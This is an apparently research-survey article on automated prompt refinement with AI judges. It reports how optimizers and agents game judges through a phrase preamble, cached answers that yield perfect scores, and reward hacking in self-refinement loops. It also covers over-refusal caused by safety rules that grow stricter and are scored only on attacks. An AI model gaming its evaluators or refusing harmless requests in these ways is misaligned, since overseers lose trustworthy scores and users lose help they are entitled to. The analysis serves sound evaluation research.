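Wahi calls the gain "entirely lexical camouflage", which goes slightly further than the evidence. The judge had been failing some sound explanations because they lacked a phrase, and the preamble may have led it to pass them, correctly. The original 23.1% could therefore have been too low, just as the final 80.0% was too high. Precision can't settle this, because it measures whether the flagged clauses were really defective, not whether the explanations made sense. The two rates may also cover different numbers of outputs. A suite of up to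 100 cases could produce both percentages only if it had exactly 65, and most of Wahi's suites had fewer than 20.

### A wrong label removes a correct rule

In another case, the judge worked correctly but the reference answer was wrong. A program turned human reviewers' feedback into labels by looking for a particular string in the metadata. If the string was missing, the program labelled the document compliant, even when the reviewer's written comment described a violation. It gave that label to one agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses.

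The target model correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the judge counted this as a false alarm because of the label. To fix the supposed false alarm, the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt. With the new prompt, the model's answers matched the labels better but were worse at the task itself. The false answers in Melcer and colleagues' experiment did little harm, but most of them followed no pattern. Here, this program always erred towards "compliant", and the prompt already contained correct rules that the optimizer could delete.

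An obvious precaution is to have another model check the labels before the optimizer uses them. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Meta on a judge that reviews code changes written by an AI agent. The label checker sees each change and whether engineers adopted or abandoned it, and drops the example if nothing in the change explains that outcome. To measure how well this works, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The checker dropped 13 of the 24 good changes mislabeled as bad, but only 3 of the 22 bad changes mislabeled as good.

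The tax error was of the second kind, a faulty document labeled as fine, so a checker like this would probably have missed it. Shahidi and colleagues set theirs up to protect good changes, but a developer could set it up differently. Showing the checker the reviewers' comments would also help, since those could contradict the label.

### An empty rubric wins

Some failures came from the software around the judge. In an early prototype, Wahi used a refinement loop on the judge's prompt to bring the judge's code quality scores closer to human scores on a five-point scale. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then stopped producing scores in the required format, and the program recorded a 3 for everything, which hid the error.

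Those 3s were closer to people's scores on average than the real judge's, which were mostly overgenerous 4s and 5s. For example, if people give three packages 1, 2 and 4 points, a judge that gives each of them a 4 is off by five points in total, while a constant 3 is off by four. The average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, so the program chose the empty rubric, and only a human review caught the mistake.

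Shahidi and colleagues guard against this by measuring agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A judge that always gives the most common verdict scores zero or less, so an empty rubric would rarely beat a working one.

A good change could also fail because of the scoring program. Another rewrite asked the target model for a list of findings instead of a single record. The answers were correct, but the program couldn't read a list and crashed. Depending on the set-up, the crash either stopped the whole run or gave the change a pass rate of zero. PROCTOR's format check is meant to catch such changes before the tests begin.

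### Six rounds of work on the judge

The judge's leniency was harder to fix. One service never released the memory it used, yet the judge rated its robustness 4 out of 5, while a human expert rated it 1. Another package silently discarded every error, and the judge counted this in its favor as defensive coding. The judge had detected the fault but classified it as a strength, so an instruction to read more carefully would not have helped.

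Wahi tried to repair the judge over six rounds, using 54 code directories with reference scores. The table shows how often the judge matched the reference score exactly and how far off it was on average.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches (of 54) | Agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (starting rubric) | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions of each score | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
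| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Steps for reasoning and verification | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for subscriptions left open | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Rounds 2 to 5 added or tightened instructions, but none improved exact agreement. Round 6 kept the rubric's wording and only made the judge write its rationale before its score. Wahi's explanation is that once a model has written a score, it uses the rationale to justify that score. Wahi concludes more broadly that taking an option away from a model works better than asking it to behave differently.

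Six rounds on 54 directories are too little evidence for a strong conclusion. The first five rounds differ by at most two directories. Round 6 matched the reference scores on five more directories than round 5, but on only three more than the starting rubric. Even if the new order gained five directories and lost none, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Each round was run only once, and every model in the system came from the same family. The reference scores are also less reliable than they sound, because human experts scored only 15 of the directories and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39.

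*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the order of reason and verdict matters. Mahmud asked models whether hardware code met its specifications. Three models improved by 11 to 16 points when Mahmud put the reason before the verdict and told them to trace the logic step by step. When Mahmud tested the two changes separately, moving the reason first raised accuracy by 8 points on average. The instruction alone, with the verdict still first, tripled the length of the answers and lowered accuracy by about a point. One model answered "correct", worked through the logic and then wrote that the code was buggy. This fits Wahi's round 4, which asked for more reasoning but still let the score come first. Models that already reason at length before answering changed little in Mahmud's tests, so the fix may matter less for newer judges.

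A rationale can also make a judge less accurate. In tests on medical and scientific answers, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that two fairly small judges were most accurate with the verdict first in five of eight settings. They suspect that when a weak judge writes a mistaken critique, its verdict follows the mistake. Writing the critique first also made their judges stricter, which would help with a judge as generous as Wahi's. Mahmud's reviewers were too strict, and reasoning first made them reject correct code less often. A developer can't assume that the order affects every judge the same way.

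### When rewriting a rubric works

Shahidi and colleagues succeeded where Wahi's rubric changes had failed. Their loop rewrote the instructions of a judge that compares an agent's code with the version engineers had deployed. On 85 tasks the loop had never used, Scott's π rose from 0.36 to 0.60. Moving the judge's pass mark could not explain the gain, because even the best pass mark chosen in hindsight gave a π of only 0.42.

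Several differences could explain the better result. The labels came from running tests on the code, which is more reliable than another model's opinion of its quality. The judge also had a good solution to compare with. For every new reason to fail a change, the optimizer had to add a reason to pass one, so the judge couldn't just become harsher. In contrast, three of Wahi's four rubric changes were meant only to lower scores.

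Good labels may be the most important of these. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric that a panel of AI judges disagreed about most, without human labels. The judges' agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. In a later paper on reward hacking, Wahi also accepts that the six rounds don't show that rubric changes are ineffective in general.

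Even a successful repair can go out of date. Shahidi and colleagues applied the same method to a judge in use at Meta. The agent it evaluated had changed since engineers last tuned the judge. π rose from 0.16 to 0.51 on 17 recent code changes but fell from 0.50 to −0.02, no better than chance, on 16 older ones. The samples are tiny, but the drop is worrying for prompt refinement. Each accepted rewrite changes the outputs the judge scores, so a judge that was accurate at the start of a run may not be by the end.

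Wahi's judge had a related problem. With its final prompt, it gave the reference score for 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning, but for only 51.9% of all 54. If the 15 are part of the 54, the judge matched 12 of them and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Wahi treats this as overfitting to the tuning subset. However, human experts also scored 15 directories. If these are the same 15, some of the gap may come from differences between human and model labels.

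### Test cases that the loop never sees

To detect overfitting in the target model's prompt, PROCTOR sets some test cases aside at the start of a run and keeps that split until the end. The critic, optimizer and auditor never see these cases, and the orchestrator reads only the overall pass rate.

The tasks used to test a prompt have to be strictly separate from those used to select it. In a prompt search described in *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), the winning prompt appeared to gain 87% on tasks that had also helped to select it. On 24 fresh tasks, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The search had mostly found a longer prompt, and padding the original with meaningless text to the same length worked just as well.

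Wahi's largest suite had 100 cases, with 81 used for refinement and 19 held out. One refinement raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the refinement cases and 10.5 on the held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result in the field report that supports a claim of general improvement. But 10.5 points on 19 cases is a difference of two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by one. The other held-out sets have only four to eight cases. Suites with fewer than 20 cases have no held-out set, and these include five of the six contract and compliance suites whose sizes Wahi gives.

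Frozen cases would not have exposed the preamble of preferred terms either, because the same judge scores them. The field report says frozen cases reveal gross fitting to the judge, but Wahi corrects this in the later paper.

PROCTOR also tries to stop the optimizer from copying test material into the prompt. An added example must use invented names, follow the pattern of a case without quoting it, and state the principle it illustrates. The auditor rejects passages of about ten or more words taken from a training case.

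Specific rules are harder to check because some of them are right. A limit on the length of a contract is legitimate if it comes from a professional standard, but it is overfitting if the optimizer inferred it from three failed cases that happened to exceed it. The wording can be the same either way, so no mechanical check can distinguish the two. The auditor has to decide, and needs to know where the limit came from.

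### Cases that no honest system can pass

In early runs, agents with access to cached answers scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases, although their true pass rate was 68.1%. One badly written case revealed that they were using those answers. It required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no sensible reader of the contract would do, so an honest agent could pass at most 46 cases.

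Wahi now deliberately adds impossible cases, which he calls canaries. A perfect score triggers an audit before the orchestrator accepts any change. The alarm works even if nobody predicted how an agent would cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is an earlier benchmark built on the same idea. It alters the tests of programming tasks to contradict the written specification, so a program can pass only by violating the specification.

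Impossible cases need careful checking too. When Zhong and colleagues altered tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark, 8.8% of one type and 3.4% of another could still be passed with the original solution or with none. The researchers removed these tasks because they would have raised false alarms. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which later used the benchmark, left out another 120 of 696 altered tasks because the alteration had broken the test file. A broken file tends to fail every program, including those that cheat, which makes cheating look rarer than it is.

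In the later paper, Wahi describes a pass on an impossible case as a warning of cheating, not proof of it. Coincidence, an ambiguous case or a software bug can also cause a pass. An agent that cheats selectively may fail the case, so a fail doesn't rule out cheating. Watching the impossible case makes more sense than waiting for a perfect score, because an agent that copied the impossible answer but missed an ordinary question would score 46 out of 47, the same as an honest agent that got every ordinary question right.

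Wahi also recommends keeping these cases out of the main score. This is especially important in a refinement loop, where the critic would otherwise try to explain the impossible case like any other failure. The optimizer might then add a rule about full stops, which would make the prompt worse even though the case was meant as an alarm to protect it.

### Thirteen interventions

PROCTOR's log lists 13 rejections and reversions over roughly fifty rounds on ten suites. Six were for changes that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three were for changes that told the target model to read files or run commands, and two were for adding too many examples. The other two involved the placeholder rubric and a pass on an impossible case.

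All six harmful changes had passed the mechanical checks and the auditor's review, and only the rerun caught them. That makes the rerun the most useful safeguard in the log, but it relies on the same judge and labels as the rest of the loop. Adding the preamble of preferred terms and deleting the tax rules both raised the pass rate, so a rerun would have counted both as improvements.

Some of the other entries are less impressive than the total suggests. Wahi acknowledges that the two rejections for too many examples happened because the optimizer's instructions allowed three new examples per round, while the mechanical check allowed one. The placeholder entry hardly counts as a success for the automatic checks, since Wahi reports that the automatic selection had promoted the empty rubric and a person had to step in. Wahi also gives no count of bad changes that got through, and leaves to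 a companion paper how well PROCTOR improves prompts compared with another optimizer.

After Wahi removed the agents' access to files as a safeguard, four cases timed out because the prompt still included an instruction to open a reference file first. Adding an instruction further down not to use files when none were available fixed two of the four. Wahi then reworded that instruction to give it explicit priority and moved it to the top of the section, which fixed the other two. Because the wording and the position changed together, it isn't clear which one mattered. Either way, a target model may not follow corrections that an optimizer adds below older rules.

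### What PROCTOR leaves open

Three of the eleven failure types have no mechanical remedy. In one, the judge fails valid explanations over their wording, which is the weakness the preamble exploited. In another, the judge misjudges what matters. For example, one contract had a stray semicolon, and its 36-month initial term with automatic renewal broke the limits in the governing rules. The target model flagged the term, but the judge failed it for not flagging the semicolon.

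To make the judge less lenient, Wahi proposes dividing its work among four roles. The first would collect the facts, the second would argue for a high score, the third would argue for a low score, and the fourth would decide. If the third found a serious defect and the fourth confirmed it, the score would be capped at a fixed limit. Wahi has not tested this design. Rounds 3 and 5 of the repair had already added score limits to the judge's instructions, and agreement did not improve, so ordinary software may need to enforce the limits.

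The auditor has the same weakness as the judge. It is an AI model from the same family as the optimizer, and it reviews text that the optimizer wrote to win its approval. When the auditor rejects a draft, the optimizer sees the objections and tries again. A draft that passes on the third attempt may be a better change, or it may just be better fitted to what this auditor accepts. Wahi limits the number of attempts partly for this reason, but admits that a limit only reduces the problem.

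## When critic and writer share a model, a history or a revision loop

The weakness of PROCTOR's auditor is part of a wider risk, co-adaptation, in which the critic and the instructions come to agree with each other more than with people. It has three main causes. If the critic and the writer of the instructions run on the same model, they may share blind spots from the start. If they share a conversation history, they can settle on the same misreading of the task. And if someone revises the critic's instructions during the run, the critic's standard can move towards whatever the writer's instructions already produce.

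### A model that graded its own essays

The classic demonstration is *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), in which one model played both writer and critic. The starting material was 23 college application essays written by people. The critic scored an essay from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and wrote comments. The writer then revised the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Twenty-three paid annotators with a background in the humanities scored every version using the same rubric. Three of them read each essay, and nobody saw two versions from the same run.

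When GPT-3.5 was both writer and critic, the critic and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The critic's scores then rose well above the annotators' and levelled off, while the annotators' scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, the annotators' scores stalled after the first revision or fell in the last few revisions.

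In one published run, an essay about leading a school choral speaking team ended with a joke, "Oh, and did I mention that we got into the top 3?" The critic's feedback called for deeper reflection on leadership. The writer added two sentences after the joke, about building trust and "fostering an environment of motivation and collaboration", and the critic's score for depth rose from 7 to 9. Many readers would prefer to end on the joke. The critic's scores were also noisy, since its score for detail fell from 9 to 7 when the writer then returned the essay unchanged.

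Pan and colleagues let the writer and the critic each see either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the critic's scores clearly diverged from the annotators', and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. This result is slightly odd, because one might expect a critic that sees its own earlier advice to reward the writer for following it, regardless of what the writer can see. With only 23 essays per setting, a gap that isn't significant could still be fairly large.

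A fresh copy of the critic also scored each essay alone, without the history. With GPT-3.5, its scores stayed close to the annotators', so shared weights were not enough to cause the inflation. Pan and colleagues still suspect that shared weights contribute, because both roles would be susceptible to the same shortcuts, but their experiment can't test this because it never paired two different models.

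With GPT-4 in both roles, the gap was smaller and the annotators' scores rose in the later rounds. Stronger models may be less prone to the problem, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Both are also out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current models.

### From essays to instructions

The experiment used essays, but the same inflation could happen in prompt refinement. In both cases, a critic comments on a text and a writer revises it, without any change to the model's weights. Wahi likewise treats revising prompts as one of three routes to reward hacking, alongside updating weights and selecting among outputs.

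The critic in a prompt loop usually reads the target model's outputs, so its preferences affect the prompt less directly than an essay critic's preferences affect the essay. Many prompt loops also have no long conversation for the critic and writer to share. ProTeGi, for example, passes on only the current prompt, a few mistakes and a reason for them. But a bad revision to a prompt can do more damage than a bad revision to an essay, because it affects every later conversation that uses the prompt.

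PROCTOR, described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, avoids most shared history because its critic, optimizer and auditor start each iteration with no memory of earlier ones. The only exception is that the optimizer keeps a memory during retries. Based on the essay results, memory on one side should be less harmful than shared memory.

### Choosing a different model as critic

Using a different model as the critic avoids shared weights, but how much this helps depends on whether models favour their own writing in particular or model-written text in general. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge overrating its own outputs relative to the ground truth, which excludes cases where those outputs really are better.

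The evidence is mixed on whether AI judges favour text from their own or related models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human labels and six control judges, and found that most judges favoured the model they were related to. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that all the models shared a large preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. It also cites a test of 20 judges on answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. The task probably matters too. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports little or no such bias when four models considered verified corrections to their own drafts.

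AI judges may favour their own answers partly because they recognise them. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), harmful self-preference correlated with the judge's ability to recognise its own answers (r = 0.63). Rewording an answer might therefore reduce the bias, but it would not remove a preference that all models share.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B on school mathematics using the model's own verdicts as the reward. In three of five runs, the share of answers that passed its own check rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while the share that were correct stayed near 24%. When a different model, Qwen3-4B, rechecked two of those three runs, the share of wrong answers it accepted had risen from 34.5% to over 60%. This was weight training, not prompt refinement, but it shows that a critic from another developer can be misled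 in the same way. When the checker instead solved each problem without seeing the answer, wrong acceptances stayed at about 0.5%. That check is only possible for tasks the critic can solve on its own.

### A worked example of a drifting critic

Suppose the online shop's customers care only about whether a reply solves their problem. The critic's rubric gives 8 points for solving it and 2 for opening with sympathy. At the start, 70% of replies solve the problem and 30% open with sympathy, so the critic's average score is 8 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 6.2. Customers would give 10 to a reply that solves the problem and 0 to any other, for an average of 7.0.

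In each round, the optimizer strengthens the prompt's rule about sympathy, and the target model's replies focus slightly less on the problem. A model then revises the rubric to reward what the highest-scoring replies have in common, which moves two more points to sympathy. The numbers are invented.

| Round | Points for solving / sympathy | Replies that solve the problem | Replies with sympathy | Current critic's average | Original critic's average | Customers' average | Current critic's error on 100 old replies |
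|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 / 2 | 70% | 30% | 6.2 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 6 / 4 | 68% | 80% | 7.3 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 4 / 6 | 64% | 95% | 8.3 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 / 8 | 60% | 100% | 9.2 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 4.6 |

The scores recorded in the loop rise steadily from 6.2 to 9.2, but customer ratings of new replies, if collected, would show a fall from 7.0 to 6.0.

The last column comes from 100 replies that the shop saved at the start, along with customers' ratings. Each new version of the critic scores the same set. When a reply has just one of the two features, the critic's score is off by the number of points the rubric gives for sympathy. If the features are independent, 58 of the 100 replies have just one, so the average error rises from 0.58 × 2 to 0.58 × 8. Since the replies don't change, the growing error must come from the critic.

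The shop could also keep the original critic and have it score the new replies. The gain would then be 0.6 points instead of 3.0, so most of the apparent progress came from changing the rubric. The remaining 0.6 points appear because the original rubric also rewarded sympathy. An old copy of the critic can therefore show that the standard has changed, but it can't replace the customers' ratings.

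### Fitting a rubric to known outcomes, then freezing it

The critic in this example drifted because nothing outside the loop constrained its revisions. In RubricForge, by contrast, known outcomes decide which revisions to keep. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, run GEPA on the critic's rubric. The critic grades recorded attempts by a customer service agent, and a program has already established which attempts succeeded by checking the final state of the database. A model reads the attempts that the critic misjudged, along with their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric to describe visible signs of success or failure. The program keeps the rubric that agrees best with the outcomes of 26 other attempts and then freezes it. (Melcer and colleagues also tuned a critic against an answer key, but alongside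 the target model's prompt.)

On 62 new attempts, 52 of which had failed, the starting rubric wrongly passed nine failures and the new one passed six. Quinn and colleagues call this roughly half as many, but it is only a third fewer. In one of the three corrected cases, the booking system had returned the error "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded.

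Overall agreement with the true outcomes rose from 72.6% to 77.4%, which was not significant. The two rubrics disagreed on only three attempts, and all three would favour the same rubric by chance a quarter of the time, so the test couldn't have found an effect. Quinn and colleagues nevertheless take the result as a genuine near-tie. Both rubrics also identified only two of the ten real successes. On a second benchmark, for online shopping, wrong passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

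Freezing the rubric prevents it from drifting towards the agent, but the agent can still adapt to the rubric. Quinn and colleagues tested the rubric on existing recordings and didn't optimize an agent against it, so it is unclear how reliable it would remain in a refinement loop.

### The case against a fixed critic

A frozen critic can go out of date, as the code judge at Meta did. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) calls a fixed judge's loss of agreement with people *judge drift*. The study used conversations with online shopping assistants, and people had scored these conversations for bias, toxicity and personalization. The judge evaluated 500 turns in order, and the system revised the judge's prompt at six scheduled points using the human scores up to then. After turn 214, the mix of high and low human scores changed abruptly.

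In one set-up, GPT-5.4 wrote twelve candidate rubrics for each revision, and the program kept the best, or the old one if none beat it. On one type of stream, the judge's average error just before the change was 0.37 on a five-point scale, 58% lower than with its original prompt. Just after the change, before the next revision, the error was 0.66, 12% higher than with the original prompt. By the end it was 0.52, 25% lower than with the original prompt. The revisions had probably fitted the judge to the earlier conversations, so frequent updating isn't a complete answer either. Timing the revisions did help, since revising the prompt whenever the error over the last 20 turns reached 0.4 lowered the error for the whole stream from 0.53 to 0.47.

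Kleinkop and colleagues gave the system a human score immediately after every turn, which few companies could afford. Also, the shift in their study came from the choice of conversations, whereas in a refinement loop the outputs move towards whatever the critic rewards, which is probably harder for the critic to handle.

A model trained against a fixed scorer can even get worse during a single training run. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and had three AI judges rate their conversations. With a fixed reward model, one judge's ratings peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. With new penalties added during training, that judge's ratings peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The other two judges gave similar results.

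### Updating the rubric and the model together

Some systems go further and keep changing the critic's rubric while the target model learns. EvoRubrics, EvoLM and RACE do this by training weights, but the standard they revise is a written rubric, so there is still the question of what keeps it consistent with people's judgement.

In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions while updating a rubric writer, built on the same base model, at every step. The rubric writer earned reward for writing criteria that separated good answers from bad ones, covering different topics, staying close to a set of pre-written rubrics, and helping the model score better on those rubrics. The pre-written rubrics were the main outside reference, and a fixed DeepSeek model applied all the rubrics. Ding and colleagues also tried a version without the pre-written rubrics.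 The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model, in percent except for MT-Bench, which is out of 10.

| Training | HealthBench (same source as the training questions) | RaR-Medicine (other medical questions) | MT-Bench (general conversation, first turn) | FollowBench (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| Pre-written rubrics, never updated | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
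| Joint updates with the anchor | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
| Joint updates without the anchor | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

Without the anchor, the model kept most of its gain on HealthBench but did worse than the untrained model on everything else, so HealthBench alone would not have shown how much the anchor mattered. The fixed rubrics did about as badly outside HealthBench, so an anchor isn't enough by itself. Only the combination avoided large losses. These are single runs, and the same DeepSeek model was the judge in training and testing, so part of the HealthBench gain may be overfitting to that judge. Ding and colleagues also warn that training both roles from one base model may amplify shared biases.

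*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses no pre-written rubrics or human labels. One 8-billion-parameter model writes both the answers and the rubrics, alternating 50 training steps on each. A small judge model with frozen weights applies the rubrics. Rubric training pairs a recent answer with an older one, treats the recent answer as better, and rewards rubrics that lead the judge to prefer it. The method therefore relies on the frozen judge and on the assumption that training improves the answers. If the answers got worse, it would reward rubrics that favor the worse answers.

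The trained rubrics also became more specific, and some for mathematics questions included the expected answer. This makes grading easier for the small judge. But the same model writes the rubric and the answer, so it could make the same mistake in both and get full marks.

The results on outside tests are fairly good. Joint updating averaged 69.3% over twelve benchmarks, most of which have answer keys, compared with 68.0% and 68.3% for two versions that trained the rubric writer first and then froze it. Li and colleagues also used experts' rubrics to decide which answer was better in pairs of health answers. EvoLM's rubrics matched those decisions 58.4% of the time and GPT-4.1's rubrics 52.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1 applied the experts' rubrics, so this isn't a direct comparison with people. The figures are for the trained rubric writer, so they don't show whether agreement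 with experts rose or fell during training.

RACE updates the rubrics when they stop being useful. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, first examined a model trained on EvoLM's fixed schedule. After 800 steps, 29% of questions had answers that all received the same score, and the model learns nothing from these questions. After 1,000 steps, the share was 44%. RACE switches to training the rubrics when too many questions have uniformly high scores, and switches back to training the model when the rubrics stop improving. With RACE, the share of uninformative questions stayed between 22% and 25% late in training.

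RACE has a weaker anchor than EvoRubrics. It trains new rubrics on pairs of answers that the old rubric scored almost equally, and it treats the old rubric's ranking as correct. A new rubric earns more reward for widening the gap between the scores and loses reward for reversing their order. If the old rubric scored the worse answer slightly higher, a new rubric that corrected the mistake would lose reward.

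The finished rubrics still did better than EvoLM's on outside tests, scoring 62.2% against 57.9% on a benchmark of judging ability when GPT-5.4 applied them. The trained model also averaged 73.0% on eight tasks, against 71.3% for EvoLM. Chen and colleagues chose tasks in areas such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, where an answer key can expose a bad rubric. A shop that used the method to improve its chatbot's tone would have no answer key, and the only part of the loop that stayed fixed would be a judge with 1.7 billion weights.

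## Safety instructions scored on attacks alone, and over-refusal

People keep finding new ways to attack AI systems, which is a reason to let a critic rewrite its own safety rule as attacks come in. *MetaSC* (Gallego, 2025) describes a system that does this after every exchange. Its main test used only attacks, so it could show that a rule was too weak but not that it was too strict.

### A principle rewritten after every exchange

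MetaSC starts with ordinary self-critique, in which a model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and revises the answer. A second critic, the meta-critic, then reads the whole exchange and rewrites the principle for the next request, without any test of whether the new principle works better than the old one.

The meta-critic's instructions encourage stricter wording. They state every time that the last critique and revision "were insufficient", even if the revised answer was fine, and they call for a principle that will make later critiques more thorough. The principle must also fit in one sentence and apply beyond the example to all cases. Like the critic in Xu and colleagues' demonstration, the meta-critic is not given the option to leave good text unchanged.

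In one published run, the principle began as "Safety and harmless". The first rewrite required all responses to promote positive dialogue, protect individuals from harm and discourage illegal or unethical activities. The second required responses to discourage those activities unequivocally, and by the fifth the principle also covered harm to communities. After ten rewrites, responses had to "unequivocally reject any actions that violate laws or pose risks to well-being". Taken literally, that would include legal activities that carry some risk, such as skydiving, fasting and drinking wine.

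Gallego tested the method on 52 harmful requests wrapped in role-play stories. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored each answer 1 if it was safe and 0 if it wasn't. The table shows the average scores.

| Model | Safety sentence in the system prompt | Self-critique with fixed wording | MetaSC, stopped after 10 examples | MetaSC throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 405B | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
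| Hermes 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

MetaSC beat fixed self-critique on every model, but most of the gains were small, with larger ones for Mistral-7B and the smaller Hermes. All six models are now old. It is also unclear how much the continued rewriting contributed. The first rewrite changed the wording most, turning three words into a full sentence, and Gallego didn't test that sentence as a fixed principle.

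### What the attacks could not reveal

All 52 requests in this test were attacks, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. The test included no harmless requests that the principle might wrongly cover.

Gallego also used 80 safety questions from the BiGGen benchmark, where an AI judge rated answers from 1 to 5. Fixed self-critique averaged 4.26 and MetaSC 4.46. Several of the eight tasks require a real answer, such as explaining what is controversial about a text, responding to a moral dilemma or admitting ignorance of an obscure fact. A model that refused everything would probably do badly on these. However, none of the tasks focuses on harmless requests that look dangerous. Each task also started with its own principle, so these scores don't show how a model using the principle from the attack test would handle other requests. Neither test measured refusals of harmless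 requests, so there is no evidence on whether MetaSC caused them.

Testing for over-refusal requires harmless requests that a model is likely to reject by mistake. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from harmful requests and from clearly harmless ones. One example, from *EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), is a request for a recipe for a "dangerous cake" that could explode with flavour.

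### Attack success and over-refusal

The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with. The *over-refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Over-refusal rates are only comparable between tests with similar requests, because hardly any model refuses obviously harmless ones, such as questions about the weather.

Suppose the online shop also sells cleaning products. It tests its chatbot on 100 attempts to get instructions for making toxic gas and 100 harmless questions about using cleaners safely. The chatbot complies with 20 of the attacks and refuses 8 of the harmless questions. The optimizer then adds a rule never to discuss what happens when products are combined. The chatbot now complies with 6 attacks but refuses 26 harmless questions, including some from customers who want to know which products they must never mix.

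| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 20% | 6% |
| Over-refusal rate | 8% | 26% |

A loop that tests only attacks would record an improvement from 80% to 94%. The effect on the shop depends on what customers send. If 10,000 messages include 10 attacks and 500 harmless questions of this kind, the new rule stops 1.4 more attacks on average and turns away 90 more customers. That could still be worthwhile if the attacks were dangerous enough, but the shop can't decide without knowing both rates.

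### Measuring both rates

Even a plain safety instruction can reduce successful attacks while increasing over-refusal. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, on 100 harmful requests and 100 similar but harmless ones. With no safety instruction, the attack success rate was 26.53% and the over-refusal rate was 11.59%. Adding one sentence that asked the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to refuse dangerous requests, lowered the attack success rate to 13.81% but raised the over-refusal rate to 19.59%.

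Dherin and colleagues then searched for better instructions without using written criticism. Their program compares the model's activations, the numbers passing through its layers, with and without the instruction. If **a** is the list of activations without the instruction and **b** the list with it, the strength of the instruction on a request is

λ = (**a** · **b**) / (**a** · **a**)

When the instruction changes nothing, **b** equals **a** and λ is 1. The search tries to minimise

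−(average of λ² on harmful requests) + ρ × (average of (1 − λ²)² on harmless requests)

The first term rewards a strong effect on harmful requests, and the second, weighted by ρ, penalises any effect on harmless ones. At low values of ρ, attack success fell below 2% but over-refusal rose above 50%. At high values, both rates stayed close to those of the original sentence. An optimizer scored only on attacks would therefore have favoured an instruction that made the model refuse more than half of the harmless requests.

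Some versions in between seemed to improve both rates. The table gives changes from the one-sentence instruction, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals where Dherin and colleagues report them.

| Version | Change in attack success | Change in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence plus human-written safety text, not optimized | −3.75 | +5.96 |
| Sentence plus readable optimized text (best version) | −2.96 (−4.30 to −1.62) | −0.82 (−9.58 to +7.94) |
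| Sentence plus an unrestricted string of tokens (best version) | −2.81 (−4.33 to −1.29) | −3.59 (−6.23 to −0.94) |
| Sentence replaced by optimized numbers that match no words (best version) | −3.86 (−6.73 to −0.99) | −4.04 (−6.98 to −1.10) |

The readable version started from the human-written text, which blocked more attacks than the optimized text but had almost 6 points more over-refusal. A loop that tested only attacks would have kept the human-written text.

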